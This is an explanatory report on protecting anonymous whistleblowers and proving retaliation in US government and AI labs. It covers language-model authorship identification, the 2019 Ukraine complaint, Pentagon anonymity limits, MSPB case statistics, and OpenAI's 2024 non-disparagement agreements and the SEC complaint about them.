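If the clerk left out the invoices and the date, the pool would return to 40, but hotlines ask for those details because investigators can check them. In its guidance for complaints, the inspectors general's own Integrity Committee also asks how the complainant knows about the events, which is often the most revealing detail. The clerk would do better to give investigators the details on a separate page and ask them not to pass that page on. She can also point them to records that many people can open.

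An AI lab may employ thousands of people, but only a few of them may see the results of a dangerous capability test before the company releases the model. A report that describes those results accurately is enough to rule out most of the staff as its source.

### Identifying authors by their style

A report's writing style can also reveal who wrote it. People are fairly poor at identifying authors this way, but language models have become much better at it.

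Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web search, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the model could not have remembered them from the internet. It also found the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year.

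Accuracy depended on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. A payments clerk who has never published anything probably has little to fear from this method, but AI researchers are more exposed because many have written papers, blog posts and conference reviews. The 2020 reviewers also came from the field where the labs do much of their hiring.

A model may not need to recognize the author's writing already, because the employer has its employees' emails and documents, and the content of a complaint may have reduced the suspects to a handful. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested a similar situation, in which a reviewer suspects a few people of writing an anonymous scientific paper. The models' first choice was right 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers. A manager who relied on such a guess would still accuse the wrong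 person more often than the right one. A short complaint about invoices may also contain fewer clues than a scientific paper.

Complainants can try to disguise their writing style. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built a system that combines a language model's judgment with measurements of writing style. It matched news articles to their writers with high accuracy. Zhang and Zhang then used the system's explanations of how it had identified a writer to create instructions for rewriting the text. The rewritten articles kept their meaning and were harder to trace. But Desai and colleagues, who tested newer models, considered the available defenses limited.

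Rewriting a complaint with an AI tool also has practical risks. An employee who does this on a work computer may leave a copy of the complaint in the employer's logs, and at an AI lab the tool may be the employer's own model. The tool may also change a date or soften an allegation without the complainant noticing. Hotline staff can provide some of the same protection by paraphrasing a complaint before it leaves their office, but this does not help if the recipient gets the original.

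### The 2019 Ukraine complaint

The best-known test of these protections began with a complaint dated August 12, 2019, in which an intelligence employee reported that President Trump was using his office to seek Ukraine's interference in the 2020 election. The complaint centered on a July 25 call in which Trump asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to look into Joe Biden, a possible opponent in that election.

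The complaint went to Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community, who was bound by a confidentiality rule much like section 407(b). He found the complaint credible and urgent, and sent it to the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire. The law gave Maguire seven days to forward an urgent complaint to Congress. Maguire held it back after consulting the White House and the Justice Department, which concluded that the complaint did not meet the legal definition of urgent. In September, Atkinson told the congressional intelligence committees that the complaint existed, but did not name the complainant.

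The New York Times reported that the complainant first took the concerns to the CIA's top lawyer anonymously, through a colleague. The lawyer contacted the White House, and while the formal complaint was still in progress, officials there learned that a CIA officer had raised the allegations.

On September 26, the House Intelligence Committee released the complaint with some passages blacked out. The Times reported the same day that the complainant was a CIA officer who had once worked at the White House. It added that the complaint seemed to be written by an analyst with detailed knowledge of Ukrainian politics. The newspaper's executive editor, Dean Baquet, defended the report, saying readers needed this information to judge the complainant's credibility. The complainant's lawyers called the decision reckless. They soon told Maguire that someone was offering $50,000 for information about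 their client's identity.

Trump said he deserved to meet his accuser, and compared the people who had given the complainant information to spies. Atkinson had found some signs of political bias on the complainant's part but still judged the complaint credible. Trump's supporters argued that the public could not weigh that bias without knowing who the complainant was.

The argument weakened as other evidence appeared. The complainant had not been on the call and had relied heavily on what other officials said. But the White House released its own record of the call, which confirmed the request about Biden, and officials with direct knowledge testified to Congress, so investigators could assess the main allegation without relying on the complainant's honesty.

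Politicians and commentators circulated a name anyway. Trump shared a post containing a name in December 2019. During the Senate impeachment trial in January 2020, Chief Justice John Roberts refused to read aloud a question from Senator Rand Paul that included a name, and Paul then read it to reporters. The confidentiality rule governed the inspector general and did not apply to these politicians and commentators. Atkinson kept the complainant's identity confidential, and Trump dismissed him in April 2020.

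### The Defense Department's limits on anonymous complaints

The 2019 dispute was about naming one complainant, but in September 2025 the Defense Department's leadership began to restrict anonymous complaints in general.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officers at Quantico, Virginia, on September 30, "No more anonymous complaints," Nextgov reported. He said the inspector general process had been "weaponized" and had put "complainers, ideologues and poor performers" in charge. Ali and Stewart reported for Reuters that some current and former officials agreed that people can use complaints to settle scores.

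Accounts differ on what he ordered that day. According to the Daily Herald's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog*, a memo required the inspector general to identify complainants instead of letting them remain anonymous. But Hegseth signed several memos. House Oversight Democrats, whose letter examines the inspector general memo in detail, attributed the change on anonymity to a separate memo on discrimination and harassment complaints.

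That second memo, the Department of War's *Implementation of Military Equal Opportunity and Equal Employment Opportunity Reform Plan* (2025), ordered the military equal opportunity program to replace anonymous reporting with confidential reporting. It also asked a committee on military law to consider extending an evidence privilege to conversations with the program's staff. If adopted, the privilege could make it harder for a court-martial to obtain what a complainant told the staff in confidence.

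The Democrats argued that anonymous complaints were essential to oversight, and that restricting them could violate service members' legal right to contact inspector general offices freely. They also asked Hegseth what would happen to anonymous complaints already open.

The armed services carried out the equal opportunity change in the summer of 2026. The Army ended anonymous reports of discrimination and harassment under its program, and legal experts told Task & Purpose that commanders could now dismiss complaints more easily. The Navy and Marine Corps then stopped processing anonymous reports as equal opportunity complaints, although a commander could still act on one, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy limits anonymous complaints for harassment and discrimination*. Anonymous reports of sexual assault, hazing and bullying remained possible "pending further guidance".

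Under the Navy's replacement system, people who report in confidence can get support without starting an investigation, and can turn the report into a formal complaint later. Staff will break confidentiality if they learn of an imminent threat of serious injury or death to a particular person, or learn that someone intends to commit a crime or fraud.

An Army official told Task & Purpose that investigators probably cannot act on a vague anonymous complaint because they cannot ask the questions that would establish its credibility. Rachel VanLandingham, a law professor and former Air Force lawyer, replied that people with a vengeful commander will not sign their names. In her view, a senior officer who receives ten anonymous complaints about the same commander should investigate. Confidential reporting lets investigators ask their questions, but it helps frightened subordinates only if they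 trust the person who takes the report. Sean O'Donnell, a former acting Defense inspector general, told Federal News Network that protecting people who wish to remain anonymous or confidential encourages others to report.

Hegseth extended the restrictions to inspector general complaints on October 6, 2026. According to J News Network's *Hegseth orders Pentagon overhaul of inspector-general complaint rules* (2026), offices will consider an anonymous complaint only if it either alleges fraud, waste or abuse, or offers detailed and believable evidence of lawbreaking, serious wrongdoing, or a real danger to public health or safety. Hegseth said the policy would relieve commanders of frivolous complaints while protecting people who report real misconduct.

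People can therefore still send anonymous complaints, but the offices will disregard more of them. A complaint about a faked invoice qualifies as an allegation of fraud. It is less clear whether the offices will consider anonymous complaints about favoritism or a commander's personal behavior, which are the most common kinds in the cases that the Defense hotline refers. That depends largely on how broadly they interpret "abuse". Under a narrow reading, a soldier who saw a commander humiliate subordinates, but has no recording or document to prove it, would have to give their own name for the complaint to be considered.

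## How retaliation is proved and remedied in government

Once a manager learns or guesses who filed a complaint, confidentiality no longer protects the complainant, and she has to rely on the law against retaliation. She must take her case to the right office before the deadline. She must also show a link between her report and what the manager did to her, which is usually harder.

### Which office handles the complaint

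Most civil servants who suffer retaliation complain to the Office of Special Counsel, even if they made the original report to an inspector general. The office investigates, tries to negotiate a remedy with the agency, and can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board to order one. The Board hears federal employees' appeals against their agencies. Its administrative judges decide cases first, and either side can then ask the Board's three members to review the decision.

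Inspectors general investigate retaliation against some people outside this system. The State Department Office of Inspector General, for example, takes complaints from employees of the department's contractors, subcontractors and grantees. Members of the armed forces also complain to an inspector general. The FBI and the intelligence agencies have separate procedures.

Federal statutes and the Board's rules set the main deadlines:

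| Who is complaining | Where to file | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Most civil servants | Office of Special Counsel | 3 years after learning of the retaliation |
| A civil servant whose agency fired or demoted her, or suspended her for more than 14 days | Directly with the Board, if she prefers | 30 days after the action or the decision, whichever is later |
| A civil servant whose case the Office of Special Counsel has closed | The Board | 60 days after notice of the closure |
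| An employee of a contractor or grantee | The agency's inspector general | 3 years after the retaliation |
| A member of the armed forces | A military or Defense Department inspector general | 1 year after learning of the retaliation |

An employee who has waited 120 days without a result from the Office of Special Counsel can also go to the Board. For contractor employees, the inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate and the agency head has 30 more to decide. If those 210 days pass without an order, the employee can sue in federal court.

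The 30-day deadline is the easiest to miss, and an employee who misses it can lose the right to a direct appeal, in which the agency has to justify the punishment. If the agency accuses her of misconduct and cannot prove it, she can win without showing retaliation. An appeal that comes through the Office of Special Counsel, called an individual right of action, deals only with retaliation, but it is open to employees with lesser punishments, such as an unwanted transfer.

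Each inspector general's office also has a whistleblower protection coordinator, who explains these rights. The State Department's coordinator can discuss how to make a protected disclosure but cannot act as an employee's lawyer or advocate. An employee who tells the coordinator about her demotion has therefore not filed a complaint, and the deadlines for filing one are still running.

### Proving a case step by step

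The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Annual Performance Report for FY 2025* (2026) sets out the test its judges apply. The employee must first show that each of three things is more likely than not: she made a protected disclosure, the agency took or threatened a personnel action against her, and the disclosure was a contributing factor in that action. The burden of proof then shifts to the agency, which must meet a higher standard. California's AI law, SB 53, uses the same two standards.

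Suppose the payments clerk from the earlier examples reports the three cleaning invoices to the hotline on June 2 and lets investigators use her name. On June 20, an investigator interviews her supervisor and mentions her report. On August 1, the supervisor demotes her, citing four payments that she had in fact made late that spring.

She must first show that she made a protected disclosure. She needs a reasonable belief that the invoices were evidence of wrongdoing, so she can still win if it turns out that the company cleaned a different building. A separate provision bans reprisal for giving information to an inspector general. The Board has held that this provision protects employees whatever the information is, as long as they disclosed it lawfully.

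Next, she must show a personnel action, which is easy because a demotion clearly is one. Transfers and significant changes in duties also count. If her supervisor had merely stopped greeting her, she would probably have no case.

She must then show that her report was a contributing factor in the demotion. The law lets her do this by showing that the official knew about the report and acted soon enough afterward that a reasonable person could see a connection. The investigator's notes show that her supervisor knew by June 20, and he demoted her six weeks later. The Board has generally accepted gaps of up to one or two years. If another manager had signed the demotion without knowing about her report, she could try to show that her supervisor influenced the decision.

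In *Marano v. Department of Justice* (1993), a federal appeals court held that a contributing factor includes anything that tends to affect the decision in any way, alone or with other factors. The clerk does not have to prove that her supervisor lied about the late payments or wanted revenge.

The agency must now show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have demoted her even if she had never called the hotline. The Board's rules define this as proof that produces a "firm belief" in the judge's mind. Judges usually weigh three factors from *Carr v. Social Security Administration* (1999): how strong the agency's reasons were, how strong a motive the officials had to retaliate, and how the agency treated similar employees who were not whistleblowers.

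The agency can prove the clerk's late payments. But the supervisor faced a fraud inquiry because of her, and two colleagues with more late payments kept their grades. A judge would probably find for the clerk.

Now suppose that the agency had demoted both of those colleagues earlier in the year, and that neither had reported anything. The clerk can still prove everything she has to prove, and her supervisor is just as angry, but the agency has good evidence that it would have demoted any clerk with her record. She would probably lose. The law undoes punishment that an employee would have escaped if she had not made a report, but it does not excuse her from ordinary discipline.

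### Why anonymity makes knowledge hard to prove

If the clerk had mailed the invoices anonymously, her case would probably fail at an earlier point. No investigator could have mentioned her to the supervisor, so he could say he didn't know who had complained, and she would have to show that he did.

She would first have to prove that she wrote the report, perhaps with a dated copy. Doing so would give up her anonymity without showing what the supervisor knew in August. She would also need evidence of his suspicions, such as an email asking who had opened the restricted folder, or testimony from a coworker who heard him blame her. If he worked out her identity alone and told nobody, there may be no such evidence.

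A confidential report leaves a better record because hotline staff can confirm when an employee reported and what she said. But it does not prove that her supervisor knew about the report, and the better the office protects her identity, the less evidence she will have that he did. The Board also protects employees whom managers mistake for whistleblowers, so a colleague punished by mistake could bring a claim but would face the same difficulty.

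### What a successful complainant can get

The Board can order an agency to return an employee to her old job and to pay her lost wages, medical costs, other foreseeable losses, compensatory damages and reasonable legal fees. It can also grant a stay, which pauses a personnel action while the case continues. For someone about to lose her income, a stay may help more than a favorable decision a year later.

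Most remedies come from negotiation. The Office of Special Counsel's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* describes a chief financial officer who complained to agency leaders, the inspector general and Congress. The officer then lost a security clearance and later the job, and settled for $600,000. In another case, a Defense Department employee received more than $160,000 in damages and legal fees and a two-year assignment at another agency. The department also suspended the responsible official.

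Other settlements mostly repair damage to an employee's career. In one mediated case, the agency corrected an employee's personnel record and sealed a finding that had kept him from competing for a job. The office conducted 38 mediations of personnel complaints that year. The parties completed 27 of them, and 19 of those ended in a settlement.

Disciplining the manager is a separate matter. The Office of Special Counsel negotiated 46 disciplinary actions in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 through September 2025), but this total also covers managers who broke other personnel rules.

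### How often complaints succeed

The Office of Special Counsel received 6,572 complaints of prohibited personnel practices in fiscal year 2025, up from 4,017 a year earlier. These practices include retaliation, nepotism and several kinds of discrimination. The shares in this table follow from the office's counts:

| Fiscal year | Complaints closed | Cases with a favorable outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
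| 2021 | 2,390 | 295 | 12% |
| 2022 | 2,382 | 310 | 13% |
| 2023 | 2,879 | 289 | 10% |
| 2024 | 3,768 | 318 | 8% |
| 2025 | 6,210 | 295 | 5% |

Of the 295 successful cases in 2025, 219 involved retaliation against whistleblowers. Those 219 were 3.5% of all the complaints the office closed, but the success rate for retaliation complaints alone must be higher because many of the closed complaints were about something else.

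The number of successes stayed near 300 while the number of closed complaints more than doubled. The totals are consistent with two possible explanations. An office with about 123 staff may be able to negotiate only so many cases a year, or many of the new complaints may have been weak or concerned matters the office could not fix. The surge came during mass firings of probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two in a job, and the office concluded that those firings were not prohibited personnel practices.

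The office rarely litigates. It filed one petition for corrective action with the Board in 2025 and none in the previous four years. Agencies may settle to avoid a petition, but a threat the office hardly ever carries out may not worry them much.

Employees who appeal to the Board are unlikely to win. In fiscal year 2025, its judges decided 605 individual right of action appeals involving retaliation, including some that employees had refiled. They dismissed more than half, though some of those employees can file again. Another 108 settled, and only 126 reached a decision on the merits. The next table covers the 118 of those 126 that included a claim of retaliation for a whistleblower disclosure, along with 57 direct appeals with the same type of claim.

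| Finding on the retaliation claim | Individual right of action | Direct appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | 6 | 0 |
| The agency would have acted anyway | 49 | 25 |
| No protected disclosure | 28 | 15 |
| No contributing factor | 24 | 10 |
| No personnel action | 7 | 0 |
| Claim withdrawn or other result | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 118 | 57 |

Employees lost most often because the agency proved its defense. They had proved their part of the case in 80 of the 175 appeals, but agencies then met the clear and convincing standard in 74 of those 80. That standard is supposed to be hard to meet, so either agencies had already settled most of the cases they expected to lose, or judges accept agencies' explanations more readily than the standard's wording implies.

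The low success rates show that an employee with a case like the clerk's has a better chance of a settlement than of a favorable ruling. The Merit Systems Protection Board describes settlements as giving both sides something positive, but its figures leave out the terms, so some settlements may be worth little. The rates do not show that 95% of complainants were wrong about why they lost their jobs, since an employee may be right but lack proof of what her manager knew. Someone who loses on retaliation in a direct appeal may also still get her job back because the agency failed to prove misconduct. The rates also do not show how common retaliation is, because they exclude employees who never complain.

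Cases also take a long time. The Office of Special Counsel finished 89% of its personnel complaints within 240 days in 2025. The Board's judges aim to decide an appeal within 120 days and did so in 56% of about 9,050 cases of all kinds. If the clerk's complaint took 240 days and her appeal another 120, she would wait nearly a year for a judge's decision. *The Merit Systems Protection Board 101*, from the Partnership for Public Service, advises many employees to expect six months to a year or more for the appeal alone.

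### The removal of the special counsel and the Board's lost quorum

President Trump removed Hampton Dellinger, the head of the Office of Special Counsel, within weeks of dismissing the inspectors general in January 2025. A judge reinstated Dellinger, but an appeals court let the removal take effect in March, and he dropped his lawsuit. Jamieson Greer, also the U.S. trade representative, became acting special counsel on March 21 and still held the post when the office sent its annual report to Congress in May 2026.

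The office's position on the mass firings changed with its leadership. Dellinger had asked the Board to pause the dismissals of some probationary employees. Under Greer, the office filed a brief opposing other probationary employees who wanted the Board to review their dismissals. Charles Baldis (2026), the senior counsel to whom Greer delegated the office's work, wrote that the office would continue to defend whistleblowers and that its work made a difference even when it did not make headlines. Favorable outcomes fell only slightly from 2024 to 2025, which gives his claim some support. PEER argued that removing the leaders of these watchdogs had made them less effective just as more employees were reporting wrongdoing and retaliation.

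The Board was worse off because it lacked the two members it needs to decide cases. Trump fired one member, Cathy Harris, and from April 10, 2025, the acting chairman, Henry Kerner, was the only member. Administrative judges continued to issue decisions, but the Board could not review them until James Woodruff took office on October 28. By the end of September, about 1,037 cases were waiting at headquarters. The judges also had more work, because the Board received 20,335 new appeals that fiscal year, four times its usual number.

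In fiscal year 2025, the Board's members decided 112 petitions for review in retaliation cases. They sent 29 cases back to a judge and reversed or vacated seven more decisions, though some of these changes had nothing to do with the retaliation claim.

Woodruff's arrival gave the Board a quorum in only some cases. Bloomberg Government's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026) reported in April that one member had stepped aside in about 40% of workers' appeals of judges' decisions, which left only one member to vote and let the judge's decision stand. Kerner alone had recused himself more than 100 times, nearly always in whistleblower retaliation cases. He had been special counsel, and a Board spokesman explained that an employee whose complaint had failed at that office might doubt his impartiality. The spokesman added that many of the recusals came from the backlog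 and did not reflect the normal rate.

Each of Kerner's recusals was a reasonable precaution, but together they denied many whistleblowers a review. Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, accused the Board of "rubber-stamping" the judges' decisions.

### The argument over independence

By statute, the president could remove Board members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The administration argues that such limits are unconstitutional because the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must be able to remove the officials exercising it. On this view, a special counsel or Board member whom the president cannot fire is accountable to no elected official.

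The Supreme Court has largely accepted this reasoning. In May 2025, it let Harris's removal stand while her case continued, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*. On June 29, 2026, it ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar protections at dozens of other agencies are now legally vulnerable. The Board's defenders can try to distinguish it from the Commission, because the Court tied executive power to enforcing laws against private parties and the Board mostly hears disputes between the government and its own staff.

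Critics object that a board that judges the president's agencies cannot be impartial if the president can fire its members over a decision. In January, *The Merit Systems Protection Board’s Independence Is Dead* (Bednar, 2026) had already described the board as "a shell of its former self." *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that in August the Senate confirmed new leaders for several oversight and workforce agencies, some of which the administration had downsized or otherwise weakened. After *Slaughter*, however, confirmation may not give these leaders any more job security than acting officials have.

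### Employees who can no longer use the Office of Special Counsel

A new job category, Schedule Policy/Career, has removed some employees from this system. It covers career officials whose work influences policy. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets the government's personnel rules, issued the final rule in February 2026. On June 3, Trump moved about 8,000 high-ranking civil servants into the category (Hsu, 2026, *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers*). Agencies had one week to reclassify them, according to *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (Wagner, 2026).

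These employees cannot appeal a dismissal to the Board, and their own agencies, rather than the Office of Special Counsel, handle their retaliation complaints. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) traces this to the civil service statute, which excludes policy-making and policy-advocating positions from its ban on prohibited personnel practices. OPM's instructions now extend that description to more jobs, including those that involve viewing or circulating unpublished policy proposals. The payments clerk would probably keep her protections, but an analyst who handles draft safety rules might not.

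In *OPM Finalizes Schedule Policy/Career Rule to Strengthen Accountability*, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) argues that the old removal procedures made it "exceedingly rare" for agencies to hold officials accountable for poor performance or misconduct, and that people who carry out an elected president's policies should answer for the results. The rule bans loyalty tests and political discrimination, and OPM has written a model anti-retaliation policy for agencies to adopt. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told reporters that "the whistleblower protections are there," according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*.

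POGO's *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career* replies that without independent enforcement these protections will be "merely symbolic". An article in the National Law Review adds that Congress designed the 1978 civil service law to keep agencies from judging retaliation claims against themselves. The critics are right that the agency's interests conflict with the employee's, since an official who reports the head of the agency may now have to bring a retaliation claim to the head's subordinates. A section of the U.S. Code still forbids managers from punishing any employee for complaining to an inspector general, but it provides no tribunal to enforce the ban.

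Unions and PEER have challenged the new category in court. Some dismissed officials are also suing instead of relying on the Board. Liz Oyer, the Justice Department's former pardon attorney, lost her job in 2025 after refusing to recommend that the actor Mel Gibson regain his gun rights. In September 2026 she sued for reinstatement, calling the Board "a dead end" (Wagner, 2026, *Former pardon atty calls MSPB 'a dead end,' sues for reinstatement*).

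The administration had dismissed some civil servants by citing only the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution. In October 2026, U.S. District Judge Jesse Furman held that such firings violate civil service law and the separation of powers (Wagner 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). Furman wrote that accepting the administration's argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system.

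## OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements and what followed

The federal remedies help an employee after a manager has punished her for making a report, but a contract can deter her from reporting at all. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused.

The exit papers combined a non-disclosure agreement, a promise not to reveal specified information, with a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize a company, even with public information. Technology companies routinely use non-disclosure agreements, but OpenAI's lifelong ban on criticism and its penalty for refusing the ban were unusual.

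### What departing staff had to sign

In mid-May 2024, two leaders of OpenAI's safety research, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Former employees said little about why people were leaving, and Leike at first wrote only "I resigned." On May 17, the news site Vox published Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024), which offered an explanation for the silence. Piper had seen the exit agreement. Anyone who declined to sign it, or who signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the ownership stake they had already earned.

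Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. As a result, outsiders who heard a former employee praise OpenAI could not tell whether the person meant it or had given up the right to criticize the company. Current employees could not easily learn what they would face when they left. Leike still spoke publicly on the day Piper's article appeared, saying he was worried that OpenAI had moved away from a safety-focused culture.

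On May 22, Vox published a second article with company documents showing how the process worked. A separation letter required departing employees to sign a release of claims, a promise not to sue, within 60 days to keep their vested equity. But in two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement had to be signed within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

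A contract normally needs consideration, which is something of value that each side gives the other. OpenAI offered only equity the employee had already earned in return for the employee's silence. A court might have refused to enforce such an agreement, but an employee with seven days to decide had little time to find a lawyer. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

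Most of the departing employees signed. One refused and hired a lawyer. The company then sent him new documents, in which it no longer warned that it could cancel his equity but threatened to exclude him from future sales of it.

### Why equity gave the threat force

Employees at startups often receive most of their pay as equity. Someone with vested shares in a public company such as Google can sell them on the stock market. Investors then valued OpenAI at about $80 billion, but it was a private company, so its employees had to wait for it to arrange a sale. Companies usually do this through a tender offer, in which current and former employees can sell some of their shares to approved buyers.

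If OpenAI shut an employee out of every tender offer, the employee would still own the equity but might be unable to sell it for years. OpenAI could therefore make vested equity almost useless to someone who would not sign the agreement, and still say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

The documents that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity allowed the company, at its "sole and absolute discretion", to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. They also let it choose which employees could take part in a tender offer. Former employees told Vox that these powers worried them even after the company began to apologize, because it could give up one threat and keep another.

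### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned two years later because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign the exit agreement. Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo* valued the equity he risked at about $2 million.

A user called simeon_c suggested on the forum LessWrong that AI safety funders should compensate Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value but probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both estimates are right, the family would have had no more than about $350,000 without the equity. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticize OpenAI, though he was not yet sure what he would say, and that he did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it.

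By refusing, he kept the right to give his opinion. He still could not reveal OpenAI's secrets, because the confidentiality terms he had signed when he joined remained in force.

Kokotajlo kept his equity, although Piper first reported that he had surrendered it. He confirmed in May 2024 that he still had it, according to the Wikipedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. But he had made the decision expecting to lose the money, and few of his colleagues were willing to take that risk.

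### The apology and the signatures

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her this was a change in policy. A spokesperson would say only that the statement "reflects reality".

On May 18, the chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about canceling equity and said it should never have been there. He said he had not known about it but should have, and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

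Documents that Vox published four days later made these accounts harder to accept. Kwon had signed the separation letter that told employees they needed to sign a release to keep their equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the holding company's documents on April 10, 2023. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into those documents without Altman's knowledge, and the company did not directly answer.

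Several passages in the documents Altman signed dealt with taking back equity or blocking its sale, so he would have had to miss more than one to be unaware of these terms. Still, his signature does not prove that he read them, since chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers. Kwon's position is more awkward because the condition was plain in the letter he signed.

Altman's assurance that OpenAI had never taken back any equity was less reassuring than it sounded, because most departing employees had signed the agreements and the company had no reason to carry out its threat against them.

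### The release of former staff

On May 22, five days after Piper's first article, OpenAI told Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also said it would release former employees from their existing promises and notify them. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticize the employee.

The company did not make an equally firm promise about tender offers. A spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. Vox argued that the company should commit to keeping this practice.

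Outsiders had trouble checking how many people OpenAI had released from their non-disparagement agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post written soon afterward, estimated that the agreements had covered hundreds of former employees and noted that few had publicly confirmed their release. Its title refers to "warrant canaries", statements in which companies say they have never received a secret order for customer data. A company that receives one removes the statement, and readers can infer why. Former employees could use the same method by stating that they are under no non-disparagement agreement. However, the low number of confirmations was weak evidence that OpenAI had failed to release people, since many may not have wanted to discuss a former employer in public.

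### The "Right to Warn" letter

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* came out thirteen days after OpenAI announced the release. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The four current employees among them all withheld their names, which suggests that they did not yet feel safe despite the company's apology. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

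The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise these concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
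3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise these concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already partly met the signatories' demand about non-disparagement, but their wording was broader than the company's promise. Excluding a critic from tender offers counts as "hindering" a vested benefit even if the critic keeps the shares. A ban on making non-disparagement agreements also prevents the harm done by clauses that a company never intends to use.

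The demand to protect people who publish confidential information goes furthest, because a company would have to tolerate a breach of contract to meet it. The signatories said that people should avoid releasing such information unnecessarily. They did not say who would decide whether the other processes had failed, and a company and a former employee could easily disagree about that.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

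In June 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces investor protection laws, about the agreements. On July 1, they sent a letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* made the dispute public in mid-July. The newspaper used a copy of the letter from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican.

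According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, the letter was written on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers. The SEC accepts anonymous complaints through lawyers, so its staff can ask the lawyer questions without learning the client's name, which avoids the main weakness of the payments clerk's anonymous letter.

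The complainants' law firm argued on two main grounds in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) that the contracts prevented employees from raising concerns with federal regulators. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* reports that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC. The complainants also said staff had to give up their right to whistleblower awards, according to VCPost's *OpenAI Whistleblowers Urge SEC to Investigate 'Restrictive' NDAs* (2024).

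OpenAI denied ever trying to stop staff from going to regulators. Under the SEC's rule, however, the company's intentions may not determine whether it complied.

### How an agreement can break Rule 21F-17 without enforcement

The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to private companies too. Dodd-Frank also entitles a whistleblower whose information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million to between 10% and 30% of the money collected.

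Asking an employee to sign a restrictive contract can itself impede her from reporting misconduct. Suppose an engineer at an AI lab suspects that the company has misled investors about a safety test, but her contract says she needs the legal department's permission to discuss company business with any outsider. She worries about a lawsuit and does not call the SEC, even though the company has threatened nobody. If the SEC could act only after a company enforced a contract, it could never act against contracts that every employee was too afraid to break.

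The SEC applied this reasoning in 2015 to KBR, an engineering company that made witnesses in internal investigations sign a confidentiality statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no case in which KBR had enforced the statement or the statement had kept an employee from contacting the agency. KBR still paid a $130,000 penalty and changed the wording.

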